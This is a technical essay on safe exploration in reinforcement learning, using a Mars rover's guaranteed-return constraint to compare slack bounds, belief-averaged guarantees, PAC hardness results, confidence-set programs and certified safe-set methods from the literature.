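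This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If the unsafe share is at most η/(H+1), the expected number over H+1 steps is at most η. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the same inequality as one way to replace a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe with a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The stricter limit can be very strict when unsafe periods are long. A rover that enters a pit at the start of a 100-step run and stays there counts as unsafe about 100 times, although it has failed only once.

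Discounting gives distant steps almost no weight, so protecting an endless run would take the full slack of η, which requires every step to be safe with probability one. Paternain and colleagues instead guarantee safety up to a chosen step H. An unsafe step at or before H has a weight of at least (1−γ)γ^H in the discounted average, so if the total weight of unsafe steps is at most η(1−γ)γ^H, the expected number of unsafe steps up to H is at most η. The slack is therefore η[1−(1−γ)γ^H].

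The return requirement needs a smaller safety margin than this, because a rover that has lost its way back can't recover it. The bound on g(t) shows that permitting a failure probability of ηγ^H in the discounted constraint keeps the chance of return at 1−η or higher up to step H, so the factor of 1−γ isn't needed. The table gives the permitted failure probabilities for γ = 0.999 and η = 0.02.

| Safe up to step | Permitted 1−δ for the return requirement | Permitted unsafe share for a general safe set |
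|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.000018 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.0000074 |
| 3,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00000099 |
| 15,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

The figures for 15,000 steps, the length of the Mars simulation, are far below the precision of 10⁻⁶ that Moldovan and Abbeel used in their solver. Changing γ makes more sense. Setting γ = 1 − 1/15,000 would make the average recall time about as long as the mission, so γ^H would be about 0.37 and the permitted failure probability 0.0074. The program would stay the same size, with δ = 0.9926 instead of 0.98. The new γ would also discount the rewards, so the plan would give more weight to what the rover can learn late in the mission.

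A fixed recall time gives the same protection without slack. Because g(t) never rises, a 0.98 chance of return at step 15,000 implies at least that chance at every earlier step. But the program then needs separate unknowns for each step, about 600 million for the Mars grid.

All these methods assume that sufficiently safe policies exist. Paternain and colleagues' guarantee for a run of H+1 steps requires a policy whose probability of ever being unsafe is at most η/(H+1). For a 15,000-step run with η = 0.02, that is about one in 750,000. If every policy has a slightly larger risk than that, the constraint with slack may have no solution, even though policies with a 2 per cent risk exist.

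### Objectives that depend on the run itself

δ applies to a single run before it begins, because the probability that the rover gets home on one run equals the share of many runs on which it would, so long as recall times are as assumed. δ also limits how many runs can go badly. At δ = 0.98, the rover has an even chance of return or worse at the moment of recall in at most 4 per cent of runs.

An average reward is less informative about a typical run, because a few runs can dominate it. Baumann and colleagues give the example of an investor whose wealth rises by 50 per cent or falls by 40 per cent each round, with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but the most likely outcome shrinks by about 5 per cent a round. After many rounds, almost every investor is close to ruin, while a few very rich ones keep the average high.

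The difference between one run and the average over many affects planning when the objective is not a weighted sum of visits. Suppose a rover should divide its time evenly between two valleys. If it tosses a coin at the start to pick a valley and stays there, its average occupancies are even, but in every run it visits only one valley. A planner that scores average occupancies would give this plan the highest possible score.

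Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, study how to plan for the score of a single run. If the score is linear in the occupancies, this is the same as planning for the average over many runs, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average occupancies. For other scores, they prove that the problem is NP-hard. In their proof, the agent passes a list of numbers and decides whether to include each in a sum. The score is the squared distance between the sum and a target, so a perfect score requires solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is hard even though the squared distance is smooth and convex, properties that usually make optimisation easier.

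The best plan for one run generally depends on where the agent has already been. For example, a rover that has spent an hour in one of two valleys should now go to the other. Santos and colleagues therefore add a record of visits to the state and search ahead from the current situation at each step. When the aim was to spread visits as evenly as possible over a small grid world, this method scored 0.40 on average, compared with 0.48 for the best policy for many runs (lower is better). The search requires a simulator of the environment, and the record of visits becomes unwieldy when there are many states.

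Moldovan and Abbeel's program avoids this difficulty because its rewards, exploration bonuses and return constraint are all linear in the occupancies. Linearity is a simplification for the bonuses, because the program counts the full bonus each time a plan has the rover look at the same unseen square, although the rover learns little more from a second look. The rover corrects this only when it replans and computes new bonuses from what it has seen.

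## What the guarantee says about the real environment

A rover can fail to return through bad luck even if it knows its environment, and if it doesn't, it can also fail because there was never a way back. Suppose it considers 50 environments equally likely, and the best place to explore is the floor of a valley. In 49 of them the rover can certainly drive out again, and in the other it can't. A policy of always driving in meets a safety level of 0.98, because its return probability is at least that high, even though in that one environment the rover is certain to get stuck if it reaches the valley floor before it is recalled.

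### The average as a percentile

The safety level does limit how much of the belief can be this bad. Let R be the return probability in one environment, averaged over the run and the recall time there. The failure probability 1−R is never negative, and its average over the belief is at most 1−δ. By Markov's inequality, the share of the belief with a failure probability of at least a is at most (1−δ)/a. For δ = 0.98 and a = 0.1, that share is at most 0.2, so at least 80 per cent of the belief has a return probability of at least 0.9.

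δ alone does not imply a better figure. If the return probability is just below 0.9 in a fifth of the environments and 1 in the rest, the average is still about 0.98.

| Safety level δ | Belief with return probability of at least 0.5 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% or more | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.98 | 96% or more | 80% or more | 60% or more |
| 0.998 | 99.6% or more | 98% or more | 96% or more |

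An owner who wants a return probability of at least 0.98 in at least 98 per cent of the belief would need to set δ = 0.9996 to guarantee this from the average alone. That setting also rules out many policies that meet the owner's requirement. Testing a policy on sampled environments, as Schnitzer and colleagues did, gives a percentile directly.

### When the average is a fair promise

The average describes what will happen if the belief is right and the owner faces many environments drawn from it. Suppose a space agency sends 100 rovers to 100 separate sites, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of having no way back. It should expect to lose two rovers, and the chance of losing more than five is about 1.5 per cent. If it sends all 100 to the same site, the expected loss is still two, but it loses none with probability 0.98 and all of them with probability 0.02. A single rover on a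 single planet faces the same all-or-nothing risk.

Learning algorithms that average over a prior have the same weakness. In *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023) study an agent that starts afresh in each episode of a fixed unknown environment. They sum the amounts by which its expected costs exceed a limit, then average this sum over the prior. The average stays below a constant however many episodes there are. But an episode below the limit counts as a negative amount, so it can cancel one above the limit, and a mild environment can cancel a harsh one. If the permitted failure probability is 2 per cent, a policy that never fails in half of the environments and fails 4 per cent of the time in the other half has a total violation of zero.

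Kalagarla and colleagues also require that in every environment in the prior, some policy stays below the limit by a known margin. An explorer must therefore rule out in advance any environment where no policy is safe enough.

### When the belief is wrong

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, a rise of 1.75 metres across a 20-metre square. Suppose the orbital map shows a dip whose only exit rises by 0.75 metres. If the errors in the two heights are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, the exit is passable with probability 0.9977. The penalised return value from the dip is then 2 × 0.9977 − 1, or about 0.995, so the program lets the rover drive in at δ = 0.98.

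If the errors are really 50 centimetres, the exit is passable with probability only 0.921. Doubling the error multiplies the chance of getting stuck by about 34, because the plan's safety depended on the far tail of the distribution. If smoothing the map has flattened a rim that actually rises by 2 metres, the rover can't get out at all, but the program would still report 0.995.

The rover's own measurements are far more accurate than the orbital map, so if it can see both squares from outside the dip, it will correct such an error before driving in. The danger is greatest where the rover can't check the exit until it is inside.

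A belief can also assign the correct probability to each individual move but get the correlations between moves wrong. Suppose a valley has two exits, each passable in 90 per cent of environments, and a failed attempt leaves the rover on the valley floor, free to try the other exit. If the exits are independent, at least one is passable in 99 per cent of environments. If the same sand covers both, they are passable or blocked together, and the figure is only 90 per cent. In that case, a planner that assumes independence will report a return probability of 99 per cent, even if it calculates exactly.

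The penalised program's looseness is an advantage here. Its average model and penalties depend only on the belief about each move separately, so it gives 0.8 in both cases, a valid lower bound for either. This protection weakens once the rover starts to learn. If the rover wrongly believes that the exits are linked, seeing that one is passable will make it too confident about the other, so its beliefs about single moves will also be wrong.

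A slightly wrong belief can lower the return probability only slightly. If the planner's belief is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the right one, a plan with δ = 0.98 still has a return probability of at least 0.97. But nobody can measure that distance for a belief over trillions of environments, and in the smoothed rim example it is almost 1.

### Why trials can't settle eventual return

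No number of trials is always enough to determine whether a rover will eventually return, so an owner who distrusts the prior cannot always rely on trials instead. Suppose a rover must climb a slope to get home and can keep trying. Its probability of eventual return is 1 if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but 0 if every attempt is certain to fail. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success in the first case, the rover would need about three million attempts, which would take about 95 years at 16.6 minutes each.

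A prior gives an answer sooner, but the answer may come entirely from the prior. If the rover's prior on the success rate is uniform between 0 and 1, the computed return probability is exactly 1 after any number of failures, because the prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. If the prior instead puts 1 per cent on the climb being impossible and spreads the rest uniformly, 98 failures raise that 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and 10,000 failures raise it to 99 per cent. The penalised program is again more cautious, with a return value of about 0.27 under the uniform prior after 98 failures.

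Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this difficulty affects every learning algorithm. They study objectives written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that can express goals such as "eventually reach home" or "never enter a trap", and ask whether an algorithm can be probably approximately correct (PAC). A PAC algorithm must, in every environment, produce a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the precision required.

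Their proof uses two environments with a starting state and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with probability p, the second leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can repeat the right action and reach the goal with certainty. Until it has seen at least one move out of the starting state, however, it can only guess. The chance of seeing one in N samples is at most 1−(1−p)^N, so an algorithm that may fail with probability at most η, where η is below ½, needs

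N ≥ ln(2η) / ln(1−p).

For η = 0.05, this is about 230 samples if p = 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues show that the same holds for every LTL goal, except those where a run's success or failure is always decided within some known finite number of steps.

The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state any number of times, so it doesn't depend on the danger of exploring. That danger makes the problem worse for a real explorer. The paper's learning algorithms can return to the start at any time, but a rover has no such reset and would have to be inside a crater to test whether it could get out.

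None of this contradicts Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee, which holds on average over a prior, not in every environment, but it does show what the prior has to supply. The outbound leg causes less trouble because discounting limits the effect of rare events. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that small changes in transition probabilities cause only small changes in discounted or finite-horizon totals, but can completely change undiscounted infinite-horizon results. In the two-step method, the occupancies x are discounted, while the return values v are undiscounted and have an infinite horizon.

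### Assumptions that make return learnable

The simplest remedy is to require return within H steps. On the slope, the chance of getting home within 1,000 attempts is 0 if the climb is impossible and about 0.001 if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so mistaking one case for the other does little harm. The probability of returning within H steps is at most the probability of ever returning, so a lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. However, the rover may reject places from which it would get home slowly.

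Another remedy is to assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01 and a move fails 299 times in a row, the learner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the move can't succeed. This settles single moves quickly, but not necessarily long runs. Perez and colleagues measure how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour by its recurrence time, the number of steps after which it has probably entered a region it can never leave and visited every state there at least twice. For a problem with ten states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, their general upper bound on this time is about 600 billion steps. The actual time is often far shorter, but a learner that knows only the minimum probability can't count on that.

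Given the recurrence time, the algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in that time and the problem size. Like R-MAX, it treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as leading to success. This assumption lets it learn efficiently in a simulator it can restart, but would send a real rover into unfamiliar craters.

A planner may instead know the transition graph, which shows the possible transitions but not their probabilities. From the graph, it can find every state from which return has probability 1, and it could distinguish the impossible climb from the one-in-a-million climb without any trials. But the graph doesn't determine return probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose each attempt gets the rover home with probability two in a million, strands it with probability one in a million and otherwise leaves it where it is. If the rover keeps trying, its return probability is 2/3.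 Swapping the two probabilities gives 1/3 with the same graph, and telling these cases apart takes millions of attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a learning algorithm that needs none of this knowledge, but its user cannot know when learning is complete. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that the minimum probability is 1/2^k and aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. Once the assumed minimum is below the true one, each stage's guarantee holds. Because the permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability one only finitely many stages fail and every policy from some stage on is exactly optimal.

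If the true minimum probability is one in a million, the guarantees start at stage 20. But the learner can't distinguish stage 20 from stage 19, so it can never determine whether its current policy is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues show that optimal policies appear quickly on standard benchmarks. This is useful evidence for a simulated task, but an owner can't use it to decide when to trust a return route.

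A planner can conclude more from data when it knows which disturbances are possible. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider a system subject to random disturbances, such as a vehicle in wind. They assume that the planner knows the full range of disturbances and how the system responds to each, but not how likely each one is. They prove that the system can have a positive chance of staying in a compact safe set forever only if that set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of.

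This splits an infinite problem into two finite ones. The planner computes the invariant region from the dynamics and the range of disturbances, then uses sampled disturbances to certify a high probability of reaching it safely within a limited number of steps. Wu and colleagues certify safety rather than return, but a planner can divide the return problem similarly. It can use the transition graph to find the states from which return is certain, and then needs data only to estimate the chance of reaching one of those states within H steps.

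### Programs that use confidence sets

A planner without a prior can use a confidence set, which is a set of environments built from observed frequencies that contains the real one with high probability. For example, after enough trials the set may include only environments where a certain move succeeds between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. If the planner finds a policy that is safe in every environment in the set, that policy is safe in the real one as long as the set contains it. The guarantee therefore applies to the real environment rather than to an average over the environments the planner believes possible.

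The planner can put such a set into a linear program by adding the next state to the occupancy measure. Let x(s,a,s') be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s'. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an undiscounted version of these variables for runs of fixed length. A table of x now determines both a policy and an environment, and division recovers them:

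- π(a|s) = Σ_s' x(s,a,s') / Σ_b Σ_s' x(s,b,s')
- P(s'|s,a) = x(s,a,s') / Σ_s'' x(s,a,s'')

If the data show that P(s'|s,a) lies between l and u, the planner adds

l·Σ_s'' x(s,a,s'') ≤ x(s,a,s') ≤ u·Σ_s'' x(s,a,s'').

These inequalities are linear, and so are the flow equations and the return constraint once the return values are fixed. So the program is about as easy to solve as the one for known dynamics, though it has more unknowns.

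The solver chooses the environment together with the policy, so it can choose the most favorable one in the set. Suppose a rover wants to cross a ledge, and the data show that a crossing strands it with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. If it crosses safely, it can certainly get home. At δ = 0.98, the solver sets the probability of being stranded to 0.01, finds a return probability of 0.99 and lets the rover cross in every run. If the true probability of being stranded is 0.05, the rover's return probability is 0.95, which is below δ. To meet δ in every environment in the set, the rover can cross in at most one run in five, which keeps the worst-case probability of being stranded to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

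Optimism of this kind is useful for rewards, because an agent that overestimates a reward will seek it out and learn its true value. For safety, it guarantees only that the rover could return in some environment consistent with the data. To guarantee return in the real environment, the rover must be able to return even in the least favourable environment consistent with the data.

Checking one given policy against the least favourable environment is easy if the limits on each action's outcomes are independent. The planner works out the policy's value repeatedly and, for each action, shifts as much probability as the limits allow towards the worst next states. Finding the best policy that passes this check is a different matter, because the same policy has a different occupancy table in each environment. With two environments, the planner needs two tables, x₁ and x₂, that give the same action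 probabilities:

x₁(s,a)·Σ_b x₂(s,b) = x₂(s,a)·Σ_b x₁(s,b).

This equation multiplies unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. Leaving it out would let the planner choose a separate policy for each environment, as if the rover were told which one it was in. Hardness results by Raskin and Sankur and by Bovy and colleagues, which concern a single policy for several environments, show that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from the choice of variables.

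Independent limits remove the need to list environments, but they can make the worst case far too pessimistic. Suppose that exactly one of two exits from a valley is open, and it is unknown which. A policy that tries both will always get the rover out. But each exit's success probability, taken alone, could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a planner that treats the limits as independent has to allow for both exits being closed and will never let the rover enter the valley.

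### Zero violation and the safe policy it starts from

Recent learning algorithms combine optimistic planning with a pessimistic check, and guarantee that the agent meets its constraint in every episode while it learns. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses one such method, which needs a policy already known to have an expected cost below the limit.

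1. It uses optimistic estimates to pick a promising policy, which may violate the real constraint.
2. It computes an upper bound w on that policy's expected cost, using for each state and action the environment in the confidence set in which the policy is most likely to use them.
3. If w is above the limit, it tosses a biased coin and follows the known policy for the whole episode with probability (w − limit) / (w − cost of the known policy). Otherwise it follows the new one.

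To apply this to the rover's return, let the cost be 1 if the rover fails to get home, set the limit at 0.02, and let the known policy be to wait at home at no risk. If the bound on the new policy's failure probability is 0.1, the rover stays at home with probability (0.1 − 0.02)/0.1 = 0.8 and follows the new policy with probability 0.2. The overall failure probability is then at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which meets the limit.

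If the planner knows nothing about the new policy, its bound is 1 and the rover stays at home with probability 0.98. In the other 2 per cent of episodes, it sets off with no assurance of return. This counts as zero violation because the limit applies to the expected cost before the coin toss. Zuo and Stradi treat this as an advantage, since the agent can gather data on a policy before knowing that it is safe. That approach is reasonable for a website or a factory that starts afresh the next day, but a rover lost in one episode won't be available for the next. Even if the owner replaced it each time, the chance of completing 100 episodes without a loss could be as low as 0.98^100, or about 0.13.

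How fast such a method learns depends on the margin by which the known policy stays below the limit. With a small margin, the agent has to follow the known policy most of the time. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm therefore first looks for a policy with a larger margin, without violating the constraint, and then uses that policy as its fallback. It finds one with at least half the largest possible margin. This would not help a rover that can wait safely at home, because no policy has a lower failure probability than waiting, so the rover's initial margin of 0.02 can't grow.

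Li and colleagues give guarantees for agents with less prior knowledge. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy but not its costs can estimate those costs cautiously and still meet the constraints in every episode. An agent that doesn't know a strictly safe policy has to search for one, and its total constraint violation during the search is at most a constant that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Averaged over a million episodes, that violation is small, but it may still include the loss of the only rover.

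### Certifying a way back from each new state

Other methods enter a new state only after establishing that the agent can get back from it, rather than allowing a fixed amount of failure. SafeMDP, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, was an early example. To find the states with a way back, it starts with the previous safe set, adds every state that it has certified as safe and that has an action leading into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The method assumes that actions have certain and known results, so every route it finds will work if the states along it are safe.

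The method needs very wide confidence intervals to cover the whole exploration with a single guarantee. For 100 measurements and a permitted failure probability of 0.05, the formula in the theorem gives intervals of more than 360 standard deviations on each side, even with favourable values for its other terms. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations and aimed for safety at each iteration rather than over all of them. Their simulated rover explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable ground in a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars without entering a crater. This is good evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the settings they used.

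*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The time to update this average doesn't depend on the number of measurements, whereas the time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number. In tests, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, with no violations. The method still assumes that every move has a known, certain result.

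Slipping is the main risk for a rover, so this assumption is a serious limitation. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the assumption that the agent knows the possible outcomes of each move and their probabilities. A state passes the paper's return test if some action might bring the agent closer to the old safe set and cannot take it out of the states still under consideration. The method then discards the states that failed and tests the rest again.

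One round isn't enough. Suppose, for example, that the safe set is the rim of a crater and the agent has certified that four other places are safe to stand on.

- From the terrace, a climb reaches the rim with probability 0.3 and otherwise slides back to the gully.
- From the gully, the rover can always drive to the terrace.
- From the ledge, a climb reaches the rim with probability 0.5 and otherwise drops the rover into the hollow.
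- From the hollow, there is no way out.

In the first round, the hollow fails, but the ledge passes because both of its outcomes are among the places under consideration. In the second round, the ledge fails too, because the rover might end up in the hollow. The terrace and the gully remain, and from either of them the rover gets home with probability 1 if it keeps trying. The method also checks the way in, ruling out any move that might land the rover outside the admitted places.

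The test depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so small errors in the probabilities don't affect it unless they change whether a probability is exactly zero. It would admit a terrace where only one climb in a million succeeds, and exclude a ledge where one climb in a million strands the rover. Shinde and colleagues drop the return guarantee in their version for continuous spaces, so the agent avoids unsafe states but may get stuck.

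Methods that must be safe at every step can hardly avoid assuming that the agent knows each action's possible outcomes. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, make the same assumption and explain why. If the agent wrongly thinks an action might lead to an unsafe state, it will never try that action, even if the action is the best one. If it overlooks an unsafe state that the action can lead to, it will eventually end up there. They conclude that without this knowledge, no safe algorithm can be sure of closing the gap to the best safe policy.

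*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) does without a model of the dynamics by accepting some risk of failure. The agent chooses among whole control plans, such as sequences of accelerations, and each run must end in a region from which a reset is possible with probability at least 1−ξ. The agent starts with a plan known to meet this requirement and one known to be safe, then tries similar plans, assuming that small changes to a plan cause only small changes in the outcome.

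This is close to the return requirement, but the probability applies to each plan separately. In one of their simulations, the agent tried 1,000 plans with ξ = 0.1. If assessing each plan takes 200 runs, the number they used for their estimates, the requirement permits 20,000 runs that end where no reset is possible. Their safety requirement for the way there is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits the chance of being unsafe at each moment, not the chance of ever being unsafe.

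| Method | What the agent must know at the start | What the probability covers |
|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | A connected safe set, the exact result of every move, and how smoothly safety varies | The safety of every state visited in the whole exploration |
| Murali and colleagues | The same, with the smoothness given as a limit on how fast safety changes with distance | The same |
| Shinde and colleagues | A safe set it can stay in, the possible outcomes of every move, and how smoothly safety varies | The estimates of which states are safe; if these are right, return is certain |
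| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | A safe plan that allows a reset, and limits on how irregular the safety and reset probabilities can be | Safety at each moment, and a reset at the end of each run |
| Zuo and Stradi | A policy below the cost limit and an upper bound on its cost | The expected cost of every episode |

These guarantees hold in each environment that satisfies the assumptions, unlike an average over a belief. But a mistaken assumption does the same damage as a mistaken prior. Suppose a rover measures a square as 1 unit above the safety threshold and assumes that safety changes by at most 0.1 units per metre. It will then certify everything within 10 metres as safe. If safety can actually change by 0.2 units per metre, a certified square 8 metres away may be 0.6 units below the threshold, and measuring the first square repeatedly won't reveal this.
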